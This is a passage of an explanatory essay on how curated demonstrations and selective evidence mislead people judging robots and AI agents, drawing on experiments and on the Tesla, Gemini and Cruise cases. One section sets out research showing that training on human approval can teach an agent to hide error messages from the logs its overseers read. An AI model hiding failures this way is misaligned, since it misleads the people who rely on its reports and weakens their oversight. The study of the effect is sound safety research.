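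Knowing the rule was enough in Valencia but not in Bonn, where Enke's participants also knew it, probably because the Valencia problem was much easier. The screen in Valencia showed every red ball drawn, so any missing ball had to be blue, and two red balls on the screen meant that two of the five drawn were red. In Bonn, people had to notice how many numbers were missing, work out a typical value for each and then average all six. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that complexity matters, but they did not vary it.

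A caption on a robot video would be closer to the Bonn problem. "The best three of 50 attempts" gives the exact selection rule, but the viewer still has to work out how often a poor robot would manage three successes in 50. The caption could add, "A robot that fails four times in five would almost certainly produce three clips like these." Enke's reminder suggests that even telling viewers to think about the other 47 attempts might help, though neither experiment used clips or captions.

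### Choosing where to test

A developer can also select evidence before the agent runs, by testing it where it is likely to do well. In a US energy-saving programme, for instance, results from the first ten trial sites, which the sponsoring company had chosen, substantially overstated the average effect at the next 101.

Degan, Li and Xie studied this kind of selection in the laboratory in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023). Their 2019 working paper describes the design in detail. Each project consisted of two bins of 50 balls. All the balls in a bin were the same colour, red or blue with equal probability, and the project was worth one point for each red ball. A tester revealed the colour of one bin to an evaluator, who then decided whether to approve the project at a cost of 10, 40 or 70 points. The tester always wanted approval.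 In the first half of the experiment, the tester picked a bin blindly. In the second half, the tester secretly learned the colour of one bin before picking.

If the bin an informed tester knows about is red, they should reveal it, and if it is blue, they should reveal the other one. Human testers did this 84% of the time. If the tester always does this, a red bin is weaker evidence than one picked blindly, and the average value of the project given a red bin falls from 75 points to 67. A blue bin is much stronger evidence. The tester reveals one only when the bin they knew about was also blue, so the project is worth nothing. A blue bin picked blindly would imply an average value of 25 points.

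The evaluators understood some of this. In one group, 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed the informed tester's strategy. When the cost was 10 points and the bin was blue, they approved 88% of projects if the computer had picked blindly and 37% if it had picked with knowledge. When the cost was 70 points and the bin was red, they approved 65% after a blind pick and 46% after an informed one. In both cases, the right figures were 100% and 0%. Wrongly approving a project in the second case is easier to excuse, because a project worth 67 points at a cost of 70 loses only three.

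Evaluators who faced human testers changed their behaviour less. Their approvals fell from 60% to 43% in the first situation and from 51% to 46% in the second. But human testers departed from the best strategy about one time in six, which raised the average value of a project with a blue bin to about 12 points. Approving such a project for ten points was therefore reasonable, so the group with the computer gives a better measure of neglect. That group is small, and every evaluator did the blind half first, so practice may explain some of the change.

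Evaluators could gain from the selection even though they didn't fully understand it. A project with one red bin is worth 50 points, so evaluators should approve it when approval costs 40. A blind tester shows them the blue bin half the time, which discourages approval, while an informed tester can always show the red one. When approval costs 70, the same selection persuades evaluators to approve projects they should reject. Similarly, a favourable choice of test site is less of a problem for someone deciding whether to try a cheap robot vacuum cleaner than for a city deciding whether to let delivery robots cross its roads.

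### First and last impressions

Two people can watch the same clips and disagree about the agent because they saw them in a different order. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave 110 university students a program that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The program was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. Four of the rules relied on the program's strengths and four exposed its weaknesses. About half of the students started with the rules that relied on its strengths, and the rest started with those that exposed its weaknesses.

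Both groups worked through the same eight rules in different orders. Students who started with the program's strengths gave more wrong answers about the rules, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to relying on the program too much (misuse). Those who started with its weaknesses made fewer mistakes but afterwards underestimated how well the program recognised the things it was good at (disuse). Order had a modest effect, accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in each measure.

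Half of the students could also see explanations of the program's answers, including the parts of the video it had relied on and how confident it was. The explanations did not remove the effect of order on mistakes, and they did not help students predict what the program would find in a new image. With or without explanations, students got about 60% of these predictions right, where guessing would give 50%. But those who had explanations were more confident in their predictions.

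In an experiment with videos of a robot, the last videos people watched affected their judgments of its competence more than the first. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, analysed responses from 53 people who watched six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The robot fetched all the parts in two videos, some in two and none in two. One group saw the failures first, another in the middle and a third at the end.

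The viewers rated the robot after each video, and the average of these ratings was similar in all three groups. They then played a short memory game before rating the robot as a whole. People who had seen the failures last rated its competence at 2.0 out of 7 and their trust in it at 2.6. The ratings were 2.9 and 3.7 both for people who had seen the failures first and for those who had seen them in the middle. These results suggest that ending the reel with the red lights would help an inspector who wants the city to remove the delivery robot.

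The two experiments may disagree because Nourani and colleagues' students used the program, while Luebbers and colleagues' viewers only watched clips. A student who saw the program's mistakes first could rely on it less afterwards, and so see less of what it did well. A viewer of a fixed reel sees the same six clips whatever they thought of the first one. Neither team tested this explanation, but if it is right, first impressions matter most when people choose what to look at next.

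As a simple precaution, anyone judging a reel can score each clip right after watching it and then average the scores. The viewers in Luebbers and colleagues' study would have agreed much better that way. Luebbers and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged an ultimate Frisbee player's ability from a video. The order of the skills affected judgments made at the end, but not those made after each skill.

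A single strange moment may also strongly affect what people say about a robot. *Judging robot ability* reports six studies in which 2,660 people played a competitive game with one. Their stated impressions of its competence were sensitive to oddball behaviour, but their implicit impressions, measured separately, reflected unexpected behaviour only when it was moderately common. Viewers may therefore give a rare failure more weight in a questionnaire than in their implicit impressions.

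### Where the clip ends

Whoever edits a clip decides whether it stops at a failure or continues until the robot recovers. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured how much this choice matters by having people bet. Each of the 326 participants started with $10. Before each video, they staked $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic water bottle in the bin or on a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin.

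In the first video, some people saw the robot succeed, some saw it fail in one of five ways, and some saw one of those failures followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score from before the video to after it.

| What went wrong | Video ends with the failure | Video continues to a success |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper doesn't open and pushes the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| The arm freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
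| The robot puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| The robot puts a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| The robot puts a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A video of a success with no failure raised the score by 1.31. Violette and colleagues could not statistically distinguish this from the effect of a success that followed a failure. An editor who lets the clip run until the robot succeeds can therefore show a failure with almost no harm to the robot's reputation. The evidence that the five failures differ from one another is weaker, and just misses the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests.

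Viewers also did not always recognise a failure. Of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% said it had completed the task, although the water bottle was still on the table. In a kitchen, throwing away somebody's thermos is arguably worse than failing to pick up a bottle, but it looks more competent, and people seem to have given the robot credit for moving smoothly. One viewer of the stapler video wrote that the robot was capable but might not pick up the right item.

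Everybody then watched two more videos, both successes. By the end, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, but the average score was still lower among people whose first video had shown only a failure (3.88) than among the rest (4.58). Some gap is reasonable. If a viewer starts with all success rates equally likely and treats the three videos as random runs, the probability that the robot succeeds more than half the time is 69% after one failure and two successes, and 94% after three successes. The betting scores don't translate into probabilities, so they can't show whether viewers gave the first failure too little weight.

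Some viewers saw the videos as a record of improvement rather than as random runs. One explained a bet on the robot by writing that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved." The participants did not know that a person was controlling the arm remotely in every video, and the researchers had decided to put the successes last. A company could create the same impression by showing an old failure before two good runs, even if its robot had not improved.

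### Success rates and descriptions of failures

If clips are easy to misread, giving viewers numbers as well might help. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested this with robot foundation models, general-purpose models that let a robot attempt a wide range of tasks on request. They recruited 112 people online and kept 101 for the analysis. Each person considered 16 household tasks from published evaluations, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. Before watching the robot, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: its estimated success rate on the task, a description of how it would probably fail, and the same two facts about a similar task it had already attempted. The estimates were actually results from the published evaluations.

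Each person then watched one randomly chosen video of the task. If the robot had succeeded in 80% of its attempts in the published evaluation, the viewer had an 80% chance of seeing a success.

People used the success rates sensibly, feeling more comfortable with the idea of the robot doing the task in their home when the rate was higher. Descriptions of failures made them feel better informed but not more comfortable, which seems reasonable since the descriptions covered what might go wrong. In the final questionnaire, 79% found the estimated success rate useful, compared with 63% for the corresponding descriptions of failures. For the similar task, the figures were 84% and 71%.

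The numbers helped less with people's predictions. Only the estimated success rate improved them significantly, and people who saw it were right 62% of the time. The average success rate over all the tasks was about 66%, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the predictions from how far people agreed that the robot would succeed, and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

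People also showed signs of overconfidence. When they reported the highest confidence ("strongly agree") that the robot would succeed, its average success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of poor calibration, though it is hard to say what success rate "strongly agree" should correspond to.

A success rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. In a smaller study, Sheidlower and colleagues asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot put soup cans on a shelf. One worried about what a dropped can would do to a ceramic tile floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure could hurt anyone. In the online study, eight people said they wanted to watch the robot attempt the task repeatedly, and others wanted to know how it would cope in different surroundings. They were asking for a larger sample and different test states,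 which a single percentage doesn't provide.

### From urns to agents

People probably forget missing evidence when they watch agents, as they do in urn experiments, because the tendency doesn't depend on balls or numbers. It may be stronger with clips, since awkward arithmetic was enough to make Enke's participants forget the hidden numbers, and a video of a robot gives people much more to attend to. Farina and colleagues' receivers still guessed too high even though they knew N and saw the hidden balls after every round, and viewers of promotional videos get neither kind of help.

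The size of the error is much less likely to carry over to robot videos. Viewers bring their own expectations, and somebody who has bought several disappointing gadgets may discount an advertisement too heavily. With an urn, researchers can also calculate the best guess and measure how far people are from it, but nobody can say whether 2.6 or 3.7 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in the robot arm that fetched table parts. At least one group must have been wrong, though, because all the groups watched the same six clips.

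Viewers also have to interpret a clip, whereas a ball's color is obvious. Many viewers took the discarded thermos for a success, and correcting for selection doesn't fix that kind of mistake. Transcripts of language-model agents are probably even easier to misjudge, since a failure may be a single wrong command among hundreds of correct ones, but these experiments did not include transcripts.

None of the three experiments with robot clips varied what viewers knew about who had chosen the clips, so they can't show how much that information would change people's trust. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing everyone the same three clips of a robot folding a shirt. They could tell one group that the clips were picked at random, tell another that the maker picked the best three of 50, and tell a third nothing. The urn results suggest that the group told nothing would trust the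 robot about as much as the group told that the clips were random.

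## Demonstrations chosen by the developer

Most public footage of AI agents comes from the companies that make them. A developer can film many runs and show the best, and a viewer who knows the number of runs can allow for that. But knowing the number is little help if the developer chose an easy route and rehearsed it, cut the recording early, put a person at the controls, or trained the agent harder on the situations people will watch.

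### Tesla's drive to Palo Alto

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself through streets and along a highway before finding a parking space. The caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story, covers testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that for the video, the car used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking with nobody at the wheel.

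If Tesla had published the number of runs, viewers could have estimated how often the car completed this route. They would still have known little about other roads, which Tesla had not mapped for the video. The video also showed a system that customers could not buy. A lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the video represented the performance of Autopilot in production cars at the time, and he answered, "It does not." Tesla owners could therefore have learned little about their own cars from the system's record, even if it had driven perfectly on every road in California.

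Elluswamy said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". That is a reasonable purpose, and one genuine drive is good evidence of what was possible, but the opening caption made a different claim. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had reportedly told staff that the publicity would not present these abilities as ones the car already had. The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* points out that the caption is nevertheless in the present tense.

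### Prompts and operators off camera

Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which the model seems to watch a person's hands and comment aloud. Google had given the model still frames and typed prompts. In the video, the person makes the hand shapes of rock, paper, scissors one after another, and Gemini names the game. Google's explanation for developers shows the three shapes presented together, with a prompt that included the words "Hint: it's a game."

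A note under the video said Google had reduced the delay and shortened the answers, but did not mention the still frames or the hint. Google defended the video by saying the prompts and outputs were real and that it illustrated what people might build with Gemini. But the model had acted in an easier state than the one viewers saw, because recognising a game from three chosen pictures and a hint is easier than picking it out of live video. Asking how many takes Google had filmed would not have revealed this difference to a viewer.

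Viewers of a robot demonstration may not be told that a person is controlling the robot. Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in October 2024, and reporters soon established that people had remotely controlled much of what the robots did. Some operators admitted this when guests asked, but Tesla had not announced it from the stage. A remotely controlled demonstration still shows that the robot's hardware can hold a cup and pour a drink, but it provides almost no evidence about the policy, because a person was choosing the actions.

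### Who saw the end of the Cruise video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then, because it had not detected her underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her for about 20 feet. A clip that ended at the first stop would show an accident that another driver had caused, and would leave out the serious fault that the Cruise car showed moments later.

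The most detailed account of what Cruise showed to whom is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its report is a better guide to what the company knew than to what officials saw.

Cruise had a 14-second clip within minutes of the accident. Employees slowed it down to make a 21-second version for reporters that ended at about the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. Shortly after 1 a.m., the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, cut a four-second version that showed only the Nissan hitting her. The head of government affairs wanted to show regulators this version first to establish that the human driver was at fault, and then show them the whole scene. Another executive asked for a version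 that stopped once the woman had landed in front of the car, and an engineer made a 12-second one.

According to Quinn Emanuel, the people who ordered these cuts did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., the same engineer told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, confirmed this, and employees received a link to it at 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's meetings with officials began. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone showed officials the four-second clip and thought it unlikely that officials saw the 12-second one. The plan was to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

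| Audience | Time on 3 October | What Cruise showed | What the audience learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | From the night before | The 21-second clip | Nothing about the dragging |
| Mayor's office | 9:05 a.m. | The full video, twice, over a poor connection | An official reportedly noticed the car move again, but nobody discussed the dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | 10:30 a.m. | The full video, but the end did not play | Nothing about the dragging until a copy arrived that afternoon |
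| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Nothing about the dragging, according to the DMV |
| California Public Utilities Commission | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | No video | Nothing about the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | The full video, up to six times | That the car had moved with the woman underneath |

The last meeting shows that the full video was clear enough when it played properly. A city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of them had never seen the video before, and one compared the sight of the car moving again to a "jolt of lightning". But a Cruise vice-president who had watched it at the mayor's office that morning said she noticed the car move without noticing that it was dragging anyone.

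California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told Bloomberg News that it had shown them the full video several times. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting supported the company's account, and a search of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Both accounts may be honest, since Cruise's staff remembered the video freezing, and some remembered officials looking away in shock after the first impact.

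The DMV later asked for a longer recording, and on 13 October Cruise showed it nine minutes of footage from six cameras. The footage left out the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and the dragging. It was twelve times as long as the full video but contained less of the information the officials most needed. One of them reportedly asked where the nine-camera view was, which suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of the full video ten days earlier.

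The Public Utilities Commission did not see the video on 3 October. Cruise's employee remembered offering to show it over the phone and being turned down, but the official he called denied this in a statement filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023). She also said he had told her that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the commission, said in a separate declaration that the commission received video of the further movement on 19 October, in reply to a formal request.

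Reporters got the most misleading account. On the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders decided not to show them the full video. Staff kept saying into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, although senior communications staff knew by then that this was false. The 21-second clip was genuine, but it ended too early to show that the statement was false.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Later penalties depended heavily on what Cruise had failed to describe. NHTSA had the full video before it received Cruise's first written report, but the first two reports omitted the dragging, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 then imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The state utilities commission settled for $112,500, which was the maximum fine for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).

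Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and the decision to show the video without explaining it. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports a $500,000 fine. The false record was the written report. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had stopped the end of the video from playing at the NHTSA meeting.

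### Training harder on the roads people watch

A developer can also influence a demonstration without altering the recording. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had prioritised data from routes driven by Musk and by well-known makers of videos about Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024) summarises the report, which relied on more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymous. They said clips from Musk's cars received meticulous scrutiny and data from prominent YouTubers received "VIP" treatment. According to Notebookcheck, one employee described an instruction to concentrate on routes around Twitter's San Francisco headquarters at about the time Musk bought the company.

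These accounts come from insiders and don't measure how much better the software became on the favoured routes. Some of the difference may also have innocent causes. Electrek's writer had earlier suspected that the software worked better on the west coast because Tesla trained it mostly on roads there. A company might also reasonably study the cars of people who drive a lot and describe faults well.

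If the accounts are right, though, an honest video maker could mislead viewers without knowing it. Suppose the software needs the driver to intervene on 1% of miles along a YouTuber's usual roads and on 10% of miles elsewhere, with each mile independent. The YouTuber has a 74% chance of completing a 30-mile drive without intervening, while a viewer driving the same distance elsewhere has a 4% chance. Even if the YouTuber published every drive uncut, the videos would greatly overstate how well the software works on the viewer's roads.

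### Training on a viewer's approval

An agent can learn to look good even if nobody at the company wants it to. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs or runs and the training rewards what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of each run.

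In their model, a run has a true value G, but the viewer has to estimate it from what is visible. Call the estimate G_obs. The viewer prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

σ(β × (G_obs(1) − G_obs(2))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β measures how consistently the viewer picks the run that looks better. With enough comparisons, training can work out G_obs up to a constant. It then produces a policy that maximises G_obs, because the comparisons contain no separate information about G.

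Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software. The user sees only a log, and the agent can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it takes longer to discover. The installation succeeds half the time. If the package doesn't appear in the log, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the error, and so values the run at −3.

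| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to someone reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

Visible errors would serve the user best, but training on the user's approval teaches the agent to hide them. With these values, the agent gets more approval by hiding errors until the user is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated viewer, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

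More suspicion from the viewer does not always help. In one of these simulations, the installation had a 10% chance of success and the viewer was 90% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. The agent should have skipped the installation, but it learned to attempt it with errors visible because the viewer would probably have taken skipping it for a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must appear whenever the policies that look best differ from those that are best. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. The difference J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A best-looking policy that is not truly best has a lower J and a higher J_obs than a truly best policy that does not look best, so its J_obs − J is larger. The viewer must therefore either overestimate the best-looking policy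 more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification because the agent has given up some real value to make a better impression. The proof assumes that a given state always looks the same to the viewer.

Deceptive inflation does not require the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues mention an early experiment in which people judging the movements of a simulated robot hand mistakenly thought it was holding an object, because it had learned to move between the object and the camera. Similarly, a company that trained a delivery robot on viewers' ratings of short clips might get a robot that stops conspicuously at every kerb but drives badly after the point where a clip would have ended.

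Training can correct for what viewers miss if the developer knows how viewers interpret what they see. Lang and colleagues applied this correction to four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, other preferences would have produced the same choices, so the comparisons were not enough to identify the user's real ones. Real viewers would be harder to model, since their beliefs are unknown and differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues also note that the problem would disappear if viewers knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but such viewers would have little need to watch the agent.

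### Reasons to let developers choose

Developers still have good reasons to choose some of what people see. Investors and other engineers often want to know what has become possible, and may not care yet how often the agent succeeds. For them, the best run is the right one to show, because a random one might waste their time.

Developers also know which moments to examine. Cruise's engineer used technical data that no outsider had to work out that the car had moved, nearly three hours before his colleagues received the full video. An official choosing clips at random from Cruise's archive would have had almost no chance of finding the footage of those 20 feet, because this was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record was also relevant, and Cruise had a fair interest in not being judged on one terrible clip alone. But the record couldn't excuse the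 car's behaviour after the collision, since very few of those miles can have tested what the car did with a person underneath it.

Someone also has to keep demonstrations short. The 45-second video was more useful to the DMV than nine minutes of footage, though it would have been easier to follow if someone had told the officials to watch the car after it stopped. There can also be humane reasons to cut a video. According to Quinn Emanuel's interviewees, Vogt wanted the four-second version partly to avoid showing the woman's injuries. Cruise could have kept her injuries out of the video and still told reporters in one sentence that the car had dragged her.

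### What disclosure would repair

A useful caption would state the number of attempts, the selection rule, the playback speed, any human control and any help the agent received, such as a map or a hint. Few people would have taken Tesla's 2016 video as evidence that their own car could drive itself if the caption had said that Tesla mapped the route in advance, that drivers had to take over in some test runs, and that the cars then on sale could not do what the video showed.

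Uncut footage prevents the editor from stopping just before a failure. If the recording is long, it also limits what the developer can gain by choosing the best one. In June 2025, Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, published an uninterrupted hour of footage of a robot sorting parcels. The company said that the robot was working autonomously, took about four seconds per parcel and turned the barcode the right way about 95% of the time. At that pace, the robot would sort about 900 parcels in the hour, so a viewer can check the claimed accuracy by counting the mistakes, which should number about 45.

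Viewers of an uncut hour can't tell how many other hours Figure filmed. But if success on each parcel is independent of the others, the best of ten such hours would have a success rate only about one percentage point above the average, so Figure would gain far less by picking the best hour than by picking the best short clip. Picking the best hour would help more if conditions vary from hour to hour, for example because some batches of parcels are easier to handle.

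Disclosure does much less to correct for the choice of where the agent ran and what it trained on. A caption on a YouTuber's drive could truthfully report one take, no cuts and no remote operator without warning viewers that the software might do worse on their own roads. To show them that, the developer would have to publish results from roads that received no special attention, or let somebody else choose the roads. Disclosure also doesn't make people notice what is in front of them, as the vice-president at the mayor's office found.

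Captions can also be false, and viewers usually can't check them. Several news organisations, whose reporters had seen only the shortened video, published Cruise's false statement about the complete stop. Even honest developers may hesitate to disclose much voluntarily. A company that writes "12 successes in 50 attempts" under its clip may look worse than a competitor that writes nothing, at least to viewers who take the competitor's clip at face value.

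## Showing the states the agent itself treats as important

A developer can have a program pick the clips instead of picking them by hand. Many trained agents already estimate how good each possible action would be, and the program can look for states where these estimates differ a lot. A wrong action in these states would have serious consequences, so people have the most reason to watch what the agent does there. The program would leave out most of a delivery robot's day, because on an empty pavement it hardly matters whether the robot drifts slightly left or right.

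In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 29 works on summarising policies. Thirteen show sequences of behaviour, and eight show critical states, which are roughly those where the agent estimates that its choice of action matters a great deal.

### Scoring a state

The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that, with later rewards counting for less. Many reinforcement learning methods, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, estimate these values during training.

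Huang and colleagues give two rules for finding critical states. One looks only at how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It counts a state as critical if the entropy of those probabilities is below a threshold t:

−Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t.

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The other rule counts a state as critical if the best action value exceeds the average one by more than a threshold:

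max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t.

The average is what the agent could expect after choosing one action at random, so this rule finds states where a random action would be much worse than a good one.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) instead subtracts the worst action value from the best. In its Pac-Man experiment, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* subtracts the second-best value from the best.

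These rules can rank states differently. Suppose the delivery robot can wait, go forward, reverse or turn, and picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. The table gives invented action values for three states and each state's score under the four rules.

| State | Wait | Forward | Reverse | Turn | Entropy (bits) | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
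| At the kerb, red light, car coming | 10 | −20 | 9 | 9 | 1.41 | 8 | 30 | 1 |
| Halfway across, car coming | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Empty pavement | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1.84 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

At the kerb, one action would be a disaster and the other three are fine, so best minus worst gives this state by far the highest score. Its entropy is fairly high because the robot has several good options. Halfway across the road, only one action works, so the entropy rule and best minus second-best rank that state first. All four rules rank the empty pavement last. The choice of rule depends on whether viewers care more about the robot avoiding a terrible action or finding the only good one.

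The entropy rule works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice makes little difference. Ordinary training often produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for doing its task. Even then, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

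Amir and Amir point out a different weakness in best minus worst. If an agent has many possible actions, the worst may be one it would never consider. A car on a bridge could always swerve over the edge, so every second on the bridge would get a high score, even in light traffic on a clear day.

### From scores to clips

HIGHLIGHTS is also the name of the algorithm that Amir and Amir built to turn these scores into a short video. They tried it on Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. With their settings, it works as follows:

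1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games, always keeping the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. Score each state by its best action value minus its worst.
3. Add the state to a list of five. If the list is already full, add it only if it scores higher than the lowest entry, and drop that entry.
4. Let the game run for ten more steps, then save the latest 40 states as the clip, so that viewers see what led up to the moment and what followed.
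5. After each addition, wait 50 steps before considering another state, so that clips do not overlap.

The waiting period can keep some of the five highest-scoring states off the list. If a state that scores 12 makes the list, it will block one that scores 30 and comes twenty steps later, too late to appear in the same clip. A program that worked from saved recordings could avoid this, and Amir and Amir say the algorithm is easy to adapt.

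The five clips might also all show the same kind of moment, such as a narrow escape from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state on the list and replaces it if the new one scores higher. A less important state can then stay on the list because it differs from the others. Huang and colleagues solved the same problem by sorting the top tenth of states into ten groups of similar states and showing the highest-scoring state from each.

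High scores tend to come late in a chain of decisions. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied best minus worst to Pac-Man and found that the important states had Pac-Man right beside the food or fairly close to a ghost. An earlier decision to enter the corridor leading to the ghost may have mattered more, but it gets a low score if the agent can turn back, because a single wrong step then does little harm. Each HIGHLIGHTS clip includes 29 earlier states, which is sometimes enough to show that earlier decision.

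### Pong and highway driving

Huang and colleagues expect viewers to compare the agent's critical states with the ones they would choose themselves. The agent might take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a trivial state as critical (a false positive) or fail to treat an important state as critical (a false negative). Any of these is a reason not to use the agent. A viewer who uses it anyway can let it act in important states like those it handled well, and take control in kinds of important states that the reel did not include.

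Huang and colleagues recruited 72 people online to judge policies for Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Participants first said which of six game states they considered critical. They agreed on two, both with the ball close to the player's paddle. One group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. The other five groups each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had made up, with one error or none. Everyone then rated the policy and said whether they would take control in each of the six states.

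A wrong action had a large effect. Compared with people who saw a correct set, those who saw the policy move the wrong way trusted it less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Neither a missing critical state nor false positives significantly changed these ratings, even though the missing state meant the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. People who saw either of these errors tended to take control more often in the two important states, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11).

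Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Each group also had only about twelve people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Nearly half of the people who saw a correct set would still have taken control in an important state, although they had seen the policy act correctly in similar ones.

The second study used two policies that the researchers had trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic on a highway. One policy was trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once per 700 time steps. The other was trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once per 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. The less trained policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled.

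Sixty people saw both policies. A third of them saw each policy's ten critical states, a third saw each policy act in randomly chosen states, and a third watched each policy drive for one minute. They then rated the policies and said how likely they would be to take control in each of nine states, seven of them critical.

People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), but the other two groups were not. The critical-states group also tended to say they trusted the better policy more, while the random-states group rated the two about equally, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who saw the critical states did agree significantly more with the better policy's choice of them (p = 0.01).

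Random states unsurprisingly did not help. The two policies' crash rates are so close that, if crashes are independent, an observer would need to watch about 640,000 steps of each policy for a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The critical states gave viewers something other than crashes to judge. The worse policy's critical states included two false positives and came, on average, from simpler driving situations, which suggested that the policy might struggle with harder ones.

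The result does not show that people took control at the right moments, because it pools all seven critical states, and the worse policy is known to fail in only two of them. People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, so the reel made them trust the worse policy more as well as helping them tell the two apart.

### Choosing a Pac-Man player

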